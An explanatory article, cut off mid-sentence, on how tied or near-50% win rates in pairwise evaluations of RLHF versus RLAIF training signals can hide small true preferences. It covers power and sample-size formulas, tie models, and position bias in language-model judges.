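# Detecting small true preferences hidden by tied pairwise evaluation results

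## What does it mean for two training signals to tie?

Developers of large language models usually end training with a stage that teaches the model which answers people prefer. The model learns from a large set of choices, each made by a reader who sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The source of those choices is the training signal. Paid annotators make the choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another language model makes them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, estimated that labeling a pair costs about $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person.

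To find out whether the cheap signal is as good as the expensive one, researchers train one model on each, let both models answer the same prompts, and have a judge (a person or a language model) pick the better answer. Each model's share of the wins is its win rate. When the win rate lands near 50%, the signals may be equally good, or one may be slightly better and the study too small or too narrow to show it. If the cheap signal is slightly worse but a developer treats the two as equal, the developer will switch to it and release a slightly worse model without noticing.

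### From signal to win rate

Several steps lie between a training signal and a win rate, and chance enters at each of them.

The first source of noise is the labels, because annotators disagree. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that human annotators agreed on 73–77% of pairs in the summary dataset they used, so another group of annotators would have produced a noticeably different dataset from the same signal. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no agreement statistics. AI labellers can also be swayed by the order of the options. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, their largest labeller still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. To deal with this, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

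The labels then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. Developers fit the scores to a finite set of noisy choices, so the scores carry estimation error. The random starting values and the shuffled order of the training examples add more error.

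In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Since a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, two runs of the same recipe train on different answers and produce different models. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A study that trains once per signal sees only one of the many models each recipe could produce. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but its results still depend on noise in the labels, the random order of the training examples and chance in the evaluation. Developers also save several copies of the model during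 training, called checkpoints, and must choose which one to evaluate.

The evaluation adds randomness of its own. The prompts are a sample of those users might send, each model's answer is one of many it could have written, and the judge might choose differently on another day or with the answers in the other order. The win rate is the average of the resulting verdicts.

### One pair and many pairs

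"Tie" can mean two things here, and either can occur without the other. A tied verdict is a judge's decision that neither answer in a pair is better. An even split is an overall win rate indistinguishable from 50%.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small human evaluation in which annotators clearly preferred one model overall despite many ties. The evaluation compared a trained model with its starting point. The majority of annotators preferred the trained model on 50.7% of pairs and the starting model on 8.7%, which leaves about 41% of pairs tied. Counting each tie as half a win gives the trained model a win rate of 71%.

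The study by Lee and colleagues is the reverse case. Its raters had to rank the answers without ties, but the win rate on summaries was still 50%.

### The true preference

A study measures a win rate on the models, prompts and judges it happened to use. What a developer choosing between signals wants to know is wider than that. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, define the preference between two fixed models as an average over three things: the prompts, the answers that each model might give, and the probability that a human prefers one answer to the other. For a comparison of signals the average has to run over seeds as well, because a signal can produce many models, and over every judge whose opinion matters. Write v for a verdict, worth 1 if signal A's answer wins, ½ for a tied verdict and 0 if it loses. The true preference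 is then

W = E[ v(x, a, b, j) ]

where the average runs over prompts x, over training seeds for both signals, over answers a and b from the resulting models, and over judges j. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of W from 50%. If W is 53%, δ is 0.03.

A study with one training run per signal and one judge holds the seeds and the judge fixed. It estimates a narrower quantity, which can be called w: how often this particular A model beats this particular B model under this particular judge. The error in the measured win rate then splits into two parts:

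measured win rate − W = (measured win rate − w) + (w − W)

Using more prompts shrinks the gap between the measured win rate and w, but not the gap between w and W. For some purposes, such as a company's decision about which of two finished models to release, w is the right target, because the other models it might have trained don't matter. But a claim that AI feedback is as good as human feedback is a claim about W.

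*MaPPO* (2025), which compares ordinary DPO with a modified version, shows how much the judging method can matter. In the human evaluation, five raters read each of 1,000 pairs, and a majority preferred the modified version on 59.4% of them. With a language model as judge, the head-to-head win rate was 52.86%. Part of the difference may come from the majority rule. If each rater independently picked the modified version 55% of the time (an assumed figure), a majority of five would pick it about 59% of the time. The same preference can therefore appear as 55% or 59%, depending on whether researchers count individual votes or majorities.

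### How much noise to expect

A small example can illustrate most of the simple statistical tools for judging a win rate near 50%. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 independent prompts, never declares a tie, and prefers A 520 times.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the value it estimates, when the only error comes from the limited number of comparisons. For a win rate p over n comparisons it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured rate, from 48.9% to 55.1%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the value they estimate.

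A significance test calculates how often chance alone would put the result at least this far from 50% if the models were equal. For 520 wins out of 1,000, that is about 21% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this figure, the p-value, is below 5%, so 52% is not significant here.

It would be a mistake to stop there, because the test might have had little hope of finding anything. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If model A's real win rate is 52%, a study of 1,000 comparisons will reach significance only about 24% of the time. Three out of four such studies would report no significant difference, and in all of them the difference would be real. If the real win rate is 55%, power rises to about 89%. So the same non-significant result is fairly good evidence against a five-point margin and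 almost no evidence against a two-point one. (Power grows slowly with the number of comparisons, and small margins get expensive very quickly.)

Researchers sometimes interpret such numbers differently. *MaPPO* reports a standard error of 1.74 points for its 52.86%, which gives a 95% interval from about 49.5% to 56.3%. The interval includes 50%, but according to the paper, the result "still consistently favors" the new method. Lee and colleagues found almost the same number, 52%, and their result became the best-known tie in the field.

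### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google Research posted the first version of their study in 2023 and published the final one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Earlier work had mixed human and AI preferences in one pipeline, but no one had directly compared the two signals. The study held constant the factors that are easiest to control. Both models started as the same small PaLM 2 model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, and were then trained with the same kind of reward model and reinforcement learning. They differed in whether people or a larger PaLM 2 model had labelled the preference data.

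The first version covered only summaries of Reddit posts. In each of its 1,200 human ratings, a rater ranked four summaries, one each from the AI-feedback model, the human-feedback model, the SFT model and a human writer. Raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the SFT model 71% of the time and the human-feedback model to the SFT model 73% of the time. A two-sample t-test on that difference gave a p-value of 0.25. Raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the human-feedback model 50% of the time.

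The final version added helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For its human evaluation, the team generated about 2,000 instances, each with one prompt and several models' answers, and three raters ranked the answers in each instance. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Kendall's W of 0.6–0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since longer answers tend to win, the team also estimated what the win rates would have been for answers of equal length.

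| Comparison in Lee and colleagues | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: AI feedback vs SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback vs SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI vs human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback vs SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback vs SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI vs human feedback | 52% | 50% |

The adjustment moves the summary result from 50% to 47%, which is odd because the average lengths were so similar, at 164 characters for the AI-feedback model and 161 for the human-feedback model. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect, and we should probably give the 47% estimate little weight. Still, a defensible change in the analysis shifted the result by three points, which is as large as the preferences in question.

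The paper gives the total number of rating instances but not the number for each comparison, so estimating the precision of the 50% and 52% win rates requires assuming one. The 95% interval extends 4.4 points to either side of the win rate with 500 independent comparisons, 3.1 points with 1,000, and 2.2 points with 2,000. Even with 2,000 comparisons, the dialogue result of 52% would be compatible with any true win rate from 49.8% to 54.2%, which includes both exact equality and a preference for AI feedback that a developer would care about. The summary result of 50% would be compatible with a true win rate of 48% or 52%.

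The generous case is unlikely for the dialogue tasks, whose test split was a third of about 2,000 examples. If the human evaluation drew on that split and used each example once, the helpfulness comparison had fewer than 700 prompts and an interval of nearly four points to either side. Three raters add less information than three independent comparisons would, because they all read the same answers to the same prompt. The p-value in the first version is about what you get by treating all 1,200 ratings as independent. If several of those ratings shared a post, the real uncertainty was larger.

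These intervals describe only the noise from a limited number of comparisons between the two particular models that the raters saw. Lee and colleagues do not state how many times they ran reinforcement learning for each signal. They picked the final checkpoint for each from four candidates, using a language-model judge and their own inspection of the answers. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but a different choice of checkpoint could have moved the win rate in either direction.

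The study did detect a difference in a separate experiment, in which Lee and colleagues trained two AI-feedback models that differed only in the prompt given to the labeller. One prompt was brief, and the other had detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The detailed prompt raised the labeller's agreement with human preferences only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but human raters preferred the resulting model 59% of the time, a significant result. The evaluation could therefore detect a preference nine points above an even split. This result also complicates the comparison between AI and human feedback, because two versions of AI feedback can differ by more than the measured gap between AI and human feedback. With a worse labelling prompt, AI feedback might have lost to human feedback instead of tying with it.

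Other measurements separated the two signals. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human preferences 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2% of the time. This gap may not reflect a hidden advantage for human feedback, because the held-out preferences came from the same source as the human training labels, which favours the human side. The reward model built with the brief labelling prompt also scored 77.9%, higher than the main AI-feedback reward model, even though the language model trained with that prompt was the one that lost 41 to 59. Reward-model accuracy seems to be a poor guide to small preferences between finished models.

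The harmlessness ratings are stronger evidence that the models differed. Raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless instead of ranking answers against each other, and 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers passed, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the SFT model. A gap of 12 points would be well outside sampling noise with even a few hundred answers per model. When the team read summaries side by side for the first version, they also noticed that the AI-feedback model seemed to invent facts less often and sometimes wrote less coherent sentences. These differences are consistent with a 50% win rate on summaries, but they mean that the models tied only on one question, asked in one way, and were not interchangeable.

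### What became of the tie

The abstract of the paper's first version already slightly overstated the data with the claim that humans prefer both "at equal rates". The text also describes the preference as equal in a side experiment, where a model trained on both kinds of labels won 48% of comparisons against one trained on human feedback alone. In their 2024 conference presentation of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) claimed on one slide that AI feedback "performs on par with RLHF on summarization, helpfulness, and harmlessness". This understates the harmlessness result, which was 88% for AI feedback against 76% for human feedback. For summarization and helpfulness, the study failed to find a difference, but the data cannot show that there is none without an agreed limit on how large a difference would still count as none.

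Later surveys mostly repeated the result in this stronger form. *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) describes AI feedback as "comparable to or even superior to RLHF". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same phrase and adds a 53% win rate on summaries, a figure that appears in neither the first nor the final version of the original paper. It then attributes the success to AI labellers being more consistent, although the head-to-head comparisons never established that AI feedback had an advantage. Liu and colleagues (2026) write that AI feedback "can match RLHF".

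Some authors have been more careful. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators showed no statistically significant preference, which is accurate and leaves the question open. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase "competitive in some settings", which is probably the best short description of what Lee and colleagues found.

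The closest case to a repeat of the comparison is *RLTHF* (2025), which studies adding a small share of human labels to AI-labelled data and also includes models trained only on AI labels and only on human labels. It used GPT-4o to label the data and DPO to train the models, then measured each model's win rate against an SFT model. On Reddit summaries, the AI-labelled model won 59.2% and the human-labelled model 60.2%. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, the figures were 49.2% and 55.7%, so training on AI labels brought no visible gain over the SFT model there. If we assume that each win rate comes from 1,000 independent comparisons, two rates would need to differ by a little over four points for the difference to be significant. The one-point gap on summaries falls far short of that, while the 6.5-point gap on dialogue exceeds it.

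The near-tie on summaries is somewhat more believable now that it has turned up again with another labeller and another training method. The dialogue result is in the opposite direction from the 52% that Lee and colleagues reported, but too much changed between the studies to call it a failed replication. With a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, the summary figure fell to 56.4%, which again suggests that the choice of AI labeller matters about as much as the choice between AI and human labels.

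A large head-to-head retest with human raters would be more informative, but it would be expensive. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares two other sources of labels, the original human labels and labels from a small probe. Its human evaluation used 250 pairs of answers across three combinations of model and training method, and the paper estimates that covering its full set of automatic comparisons would take about 20,000 human judgements. If the 250 pairs were spread evenly, each combination had about 83, so a win rate near 50% would have an uncertainty of about ±11 percentage points.

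## How many comparisons does a small preference take?

An uncertainty of ±11 points would hide almost any preference between two good training signals. A standard formula gives the number of verdicts needed to detect a preference, based on its size and the rates of false alarms and misses a researcher will accept. The version below assumes that verdicts are independent and counts only decisive ones, because ties raise separate problems.

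### Deriving the number

Suppose a judge prefers model A with probability ½ + δ and gives n verdicts. Near an even split, a single verdict has a standard deviation of about ½, so the measured win rate has a standard error of 1/(2√n).

A test calls the result significant when the measured win rate is more than z₁ standard errors from 50%. At the usual 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. To count as a win for A, the measured rate therefore has to exceed

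½ + z₁/(2√n)

The measured rate scatters around the true one, ½ + δ. If the true rate sat exactly on the threshold, half of all studies would fall short of it. For 90% of studies to clear the threshold, the true rate has to be 1.28 standard errors above it, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time. Call this second number z₂. The margin has to cover both distances:

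δ = z₁/(2√n) + z₂/(2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

At 5% significance and 90% power, this comes to 2.63/δ². At 80% power, z₂ is 0.84 and the result is 1.96/δ². The 1.96 matches z₁ by coincidence.

| True win rate | Margin | Verdicts for 80% power | Verdicts for 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 5 points | 784 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,900 | 6,575 |
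| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 |

A preference half as large takes four times as many verdicts to detect, because the formula squares the margin. At the RLAIF study's estimate of $0.67 per human label, 6,575 verdicts would cost about $4,400, which a large developer can afford. Finding that many different prompts may be harder. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much language-model judges vary, uses two of the most common prompt sets, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, which have only 805 and 500 prompts.

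### What 500 verdicts can miss

With 500 decisive verdicts, a win rate has to reach about 54.4% to be significant. The study will miss the preference about 39% of the time if the true win rate is 55%, and about 85% of the time if it is 52%.

The formula also works in reverse. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), which deals with machine translation, explains that the size of a difference, the noise in the judgments and the number of judgments are tied together, so any two of them determine the third. For a study that is already finished, the useful unknown is the detectable margin, the smallest preference the study had a good chance of finding. At 90% power it is

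δ = 1.62/√n

The detectable margin is therefore 7.2 points for 500 verdicts and 5.7 points for 805. The helpfulness comparison in the RLAIF study probably had fewer than 700 prompts, so its detectable margin was at least 6.1 points. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would have taken more than nine times as many prompts.

### How often real comparisons are this close

Wilson Lee (2026), who is not the first author of the RLAIF study, applied the same formula to real votes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* The main data came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. For each of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee discarded the ties, measured the margin and calculated how many votes a reliable test would need.

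Most of the pairs were easy to separate. The median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect at 90% power. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of at most 10 points. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect. In MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were this close. Their median margin was 3.7 points, which takes 1,878 votes to detect.

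Only six of the 34 pairs were close. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all possible pairs, the share of close ones could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. They were not a random sample, because Lee kept only pairs with many votes. Lee estimates the tenth-percentile margin at 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 18.6, so the number of votes required at that percentile could be anywhere from 76 to 809. An appendix gives 13.3 points for what seems to be the same percentile.

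Lee found more close comparisons in two other datasets, but these counts are weaker evidence. In BigCodeArena, where people compare programs written by two models, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of at most 10 points. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image preferences, 710 of 5,016 comparisons did. Both analyses accepted comparisons with as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, a model whose true win rate is 70% will win between 40% and 60% of them about a third of the time, so some of these apparent near-ties are probably large preferences that looked small by chance. The analyses also report required vote counts about a quarter higher than Lee's own formula gives.

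None of this weakens Lee's main conclusion that a failure to find a preference often means the evaluation was too small, because that follows from the formula whatever the true share of close pairs. The Arena figures may understate the problem for training signals. Arena compares models that often differ in size, developer and age, while a comparison of training signals usually starts from one model and changes only the source of the labels, so the margins are probably smaller.

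### Planning from a pilot

Lee recommends that researchers first run a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive verdicts, estimate the margin from it, and use the formula to calculate how many verdicts the full study needs. If they can't collect that many, Lee advises switching to a more selective set of prompts or reporting the comparison as underpowered. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 verdicts gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 731 verdicts.

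A win rate estimated from 50 verdicts has a standard error of 7 points, so a pilot result of 56% is compatible with any true win rate from about 42% to 70%. Detecting a true rate of 70% would take 66 verdicts, but no number would be enough at 50%, because there would be no preference to detect.

If the true win rate is 52%, a pilot of 50 verdicts will show 56% or more about a third of the time. Researchers who then collect 731 verdicts, believing this gives them 90% power, will have about 19%. A pilot can also underestimate the win rate. If the true rate is 60%, about one pilot in five will show a margin below five points, which Lee treats as a sign that the study needs around a thousand verdicts. It actually needs 263, so a team that can collect only 500 might give up on a study that would very likely have succeeded.

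Planning from the smallest preference that would matter avoids this problem. If a developer would change its choice of training signal over a three-point preference but not over a smaller one, the study needs about 2,900 verdicts at 90% power, regardless of how the first 50 turn out. Choosing the smallest preference that matters requires weighing costs and benefits, which is probably why people prefer to run a pilot. A pilot is still useful for other reasons, such as checking whether the judges understand the instructions.

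### Does more data stop helping?

Lee also writes that when the margin is small, detectability "saturates" and further judgments bring diminishing returns. If the verdicts are independent, this does not follow. For a true win rate of 52%, power rises as follows:

| Independent verdicts | Power to detect a 52% win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

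The second thousand verdicts add about as much power as the first, and the gains shrink substantially only when power is already high. Precision improves more slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times the data, but with enough verdicts a real preference of any size can be detected.

Correlated verdicts are another matter. An appendix to Lee's paper considers the case in which every pair of verdicts has the same correlation ρ. In that case, n verdicts are worth only

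n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.001, the ceiling is 1,000, slightly below what a five-point margin requires at 90% power. No amount of extra data would then reach the target.

Lee checked whether repeated prompts caused such correlation in the Arena votes and found practically none, because almost every prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models. But that check cannot detect chance effects that all the verdicts share, such as how the two training runs happened to turn out. Adding more prompts cannot average out these effects.

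### The resolution ratio

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks the same question about benchmark accuracy, where an answer key decides whether each model is right. Two models answer the same N questions. For each question, let D be 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D is the gap in accuracy, g. If D has standard deviation σ, the number of questions needed to detect the gap is

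N* = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / g²

The resolution ratio, q = N/N*, is the size of the benchmark divided by this requirement. If q is below 1, the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with the chosen power.

Kotawala calculated q at 80% power for five open models of 7–8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 comparisons. Eleven had a q below 1, made up of all seven with a gap of up to two points and four of the ten with a gap between two and five points. None of the 23 comparisons with larger gaps had a q below 1. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with 12,032 questions, q was below 1 for four of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of questions on the same subject to favour the same model.

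Kotawala calls these comparisons unresolved, but this does not mean that the models tied. On MMLU-Pro, the difference between the eighth and ninth models had a p-value of about 0.007 and a q of 0.92. A result that just reaches 5% significance has a q of about 0.49. As Kotawala acknowledges, q for a single comparison is the p-value on a different scale. But q is easier to interpret, because a q of 0.25 means that detecting a gap of this size would take four times as many questions.

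If the measured win rate is exactly 50%, the observed gap is zero, so N* is infinite and q is zero no matter how large the study was. It makes more sense to calculate N* for the smallest preference that matters, which Kotawala's formula also allows. For a three-point margin at 80% power, N* is about 2,180. A study with 500 decisive verdicts would then have a q of 0.23, and one with 5,000 would have a q of 2.3, even if both measured exactly 50%.

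### From accuracy to preferences

All of Kotawala's data concern right and wrong answers, so they cannot tell us how many preference comparisons are too small. The logic carries over because a pairwise verdict has the same structure as D. Score a verdict 1 if A's answer wins and −1 if B's does. The average score is then 2δ, since a 55% win rate means 55 wins and 45 losses in every hundred verdicts, for an average of 0.10. Near an even split, the standard deviation is close to 1. Putting these values into Kotawala's formula gives

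N* = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2δ)² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

which is the formula for decisive verdicts. A tied verdict would score 0, like a benchmark question that both models get right.

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that understates N* by a factor of about two. Many power calculators assume that the two models answer different questions, and they report the number of questions needed per model. To adjust for shared questions, a user might multiply that number by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. The result is too small because the number per model reflects the noise in one model's score, while the gap between the scores contains noise from both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. A study planned this way for 80% power would have only about 51%. Three of the five formulas and tools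 that Kotawala tried, including the widely used G*Power, lead to this error if the user makes the adjustment. Kotawala says the mistake is easy to make but does not claim that published evaluations contain it.

### Why both models should answer the same prompts

If two models answer different questions, one of them may simply get the easier set. When they answer the same ones, the difficulty of a question affects both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

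Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is large if the models find the same questions hard. In Miller's worked example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and using the same questions cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Detecting a three-point gap in average score with 80% power then takes 969 questions.

The measured gains are often larger. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. Two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by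 about 8 points in a paired one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) finds that the unpaired design also has more variance in nearly all cases when people do the scoring.

A head-to-head comparison is paired automatically, because the judge sees both answers to one prompt. Researchers lose this advantage when they compare each model with a third and subtract the win rates, as *RLTHF* did with its SFT model. If all three models are nearly equal and each comparison uses its own prompts, then under the standard preference model the difference between the win rates is about as large as the head-to-head margin but has twice the variance. Each of the two comparisons therefore needs twice as many verdicts as a head-to-head test, which brings the total for a five-point margin at 90% power to about 4,200 instead of 1,052. Using the same prompts for both comparisons recovers some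 of the loss. Without shared prompts, detecting the one-point gap that *RLTHF* found on summaries would take about 50,000 verdicts per model.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured another drawback of comparing two models through a third, called an anchor. They tried 22 anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. If two models both beat the anchor on a prompt, or both lose to it, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. Even with the best anchor, the two models being compared got different verdicts on only 61% of prompts. With o3, the strongest model in the set, the figure was 45%, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts.

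This considerably raises the number of prompts needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate at 80% power takes 617 informative prompts. Their figure is lower than the 784 in the table above because they use a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. That would be hard to justify when comparing two training signals, either of which might be better. After allowing for uninformative prompts, their total is 1,012 with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. They recommend comparing models directly when there are three or fewer.

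## What can a tied verdict or an even split hide?

The sample sizes above count only decisive verdicts, but judges often don't pick a winner. Among the Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee analysed, the median share of tied verdicts was 11.4%. It was 21.1% for pairs with a margin of at most 10 points, so ties were more common where a small preference is hard to find. Some tied verdicts mean that the answers are equally good. Others occur because the judge missed a small difference, or because the procedure discarded a difference the judge had noticed. A judge can also produce an even split without any ties by strongly preferring one model on some prompts and the other model on the rest.

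### The smallest difference a judge can notice

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for reward models, does not allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older extensions that do. In the first, published in 1967, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may be unable to detect small differences, and so declares a tie whenever the perceived difference (the true difference in score plus random noise) falls below a threshold.

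Let s_A and s_B be the strengths of two answers, where strength is e raised to the power of the score, and let ν be e raised to the power of the threshold. Then

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + ν s_B)

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_B + ν s_A)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) s_A s_B / [(s_A + ν s_B)(s_B + ν s_A)]

When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong answers tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is 1/2 when ν is 3, the value Chen and colleagues assume in their experiments.

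Suppose A has a strength of 1.2, B has a strength of 1, and ν is 3. A then wins 28.6% of comparisons, loses 21.7% and ties 49.7%. Although nearly half the comparisons are ties, A wins about 1.3 times as often as it loses.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule called the choice axiom, under which the ratio of A's wins to B's wins must equal the ratio of their strengths. That ratio is 1.2 in the example, and the Rao–Kupper model breaks the rule by giving 1.3. Davidson kept the rule and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

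P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + 2κ√(s_A s_B))

P(tie) = 2κ√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + 2κ√(s_A s_B))

Here κ controls how common ties are. When κ is 1, answers of equal strength tie half the time. The table shows both models for strengths of 1.2 and 1. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula, extended to count tied verdicts as well as decisive ones.

| Model | A wins | A loses | Tie | A's share of decisive verdicts | Verdicts for 90% power |
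| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry (no ties) | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 1,270 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 28.6% | 21.7% | 49.7% | 56.8% | 1,130 |
| Davidson, κ = 1 | 27.3% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 2,540 |

The two models differ in how much evidence a tie hides. Suppose the judge had to pick a winner in the pairs it tied and kept all its other verdicts. Under the Rao–Kupper model, it would pick the better answer in 52.3% of those pairs, hardly better than a coin toss, so allowing ties mostly removes noise and does no harm. Under Davidson's model, it would do so in 54.5% of them, as often as in its decisive verdicts, so allowing ties discards half the evidence.

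Neither model fits real votes very well. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both to data from Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10% on ties when every pair of chatbots shared one tie parameter. When they let the parameter vary between pairs, the errors fell by about two orders of magnitude. The readiness to declare a tie therefore depends on which models people are comparing, and a researcher can't borrow a tie rate from another study. (The 21.1% that Lee found for close pairs would put ν at about 1.5, half the value that Chen and colleagues assume.)

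In both models, though, the better answer wins more often than it loses, however common ties are. The evidence for a small preference is the balance of wins and losses, and a high tie rate is weak evidence either way.

A threshold hides small preferences most when the judge is very consistent. In the Rao–Kupper example, the true difference in score is 0.18 and the threshold is 1.10. A gets more wins than B only because noise sometimes pushes the perceived difference past the threshold, and does so more often in A's favour. A judge without noise would declare a tie at every gap of this size, so if the gap were the same on every prompt, no number of prompts would reveal the preference.

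### Ties made by swapping the order

Researchers often show a language-model judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This keeps the order from biasing the result, but it can also hide a real preference.

Suppose answer A is better by g, and the judge adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, it leads by g + b and wins. When B comes first, A's lead is g − b. If g is smaller than b, that lead is negative and the judge picks B. The researcher then records a tie, even though the judge scored A higher before the bonus both times. The position bias acts like a Rao–Kupper threshold and hides every difference smaller than b. Showing each pair once in a random order would not help, because the judge would pick whichever answer came first and the verdict would be random.

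The judge's probabilities can show a preference that its two verdicts hide. For example, a judge might give A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when A comes second. Its most likely verdicts are A and then B, which makes a tie, but the two probabilities average 55%, in favour of A.

If the first answer always gets the same bonus, b, A's average win rate across the two orders is above 50% whenever A is the better answer. A leads by b + g when it comes first, where g is how much better A is than B, and B leads by b − g when it comes first. If g is positive, the judge is therefore more likely to choose A when A comes first than to choose B when B comes first. In the example, these probabilities are 80% and 70%, so the average is 50% plus half the difference, or 55%.

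Researchers who can't see the probabilities can sample the judge's verdicts instead. In the example, the judge would choose A in both orders 24% of the time, choose B in both orders 14% of the time, and contradict itself the other 62%. If each contradiction counts as half a win, A's win rate is again 55%, though this estimate is noisier. The direction of the preference disappears when the judge always returns its most likely verdict, which is a common setting in evaluations.

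A small judge's probabilities can carry far more information about which answer is better than its combined verdicts do. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the difference in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a labelled better answer, and gave half a point for a tie. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when they combined its two verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities before picking a verdict. On MT-Bench pairs where the human judges were unanimous, the same change raised its score from 57.5% to 78.1%.

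The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge, in a version of the test without a tie option. Its score rose from 89.7% to 90.5% when it answered immediately, and from 88.4% to 88.6% when it explained its reasoning first. Reasoning seems to push the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little to average. Averaging still takes little compute, and it matters most for the small judges that researchers use to save money.

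### Counting ties correctly

Suppose that model A wins 220 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 180 and ties 600. With ties counted as half-wins, its win rate is 52%. The standard error from the earlier example of 520 wins and 480 losses does not apply here, even though the win rate is the same. We therefore can't reuse that example's p-value of 21%, which was not significant.

A tied verdict counts as ½, which is right in the middle of the scale, so results with many ties vary less than results made up only of wins and losses. If t is the share of ties and the win rate is near 50%, the standard error is

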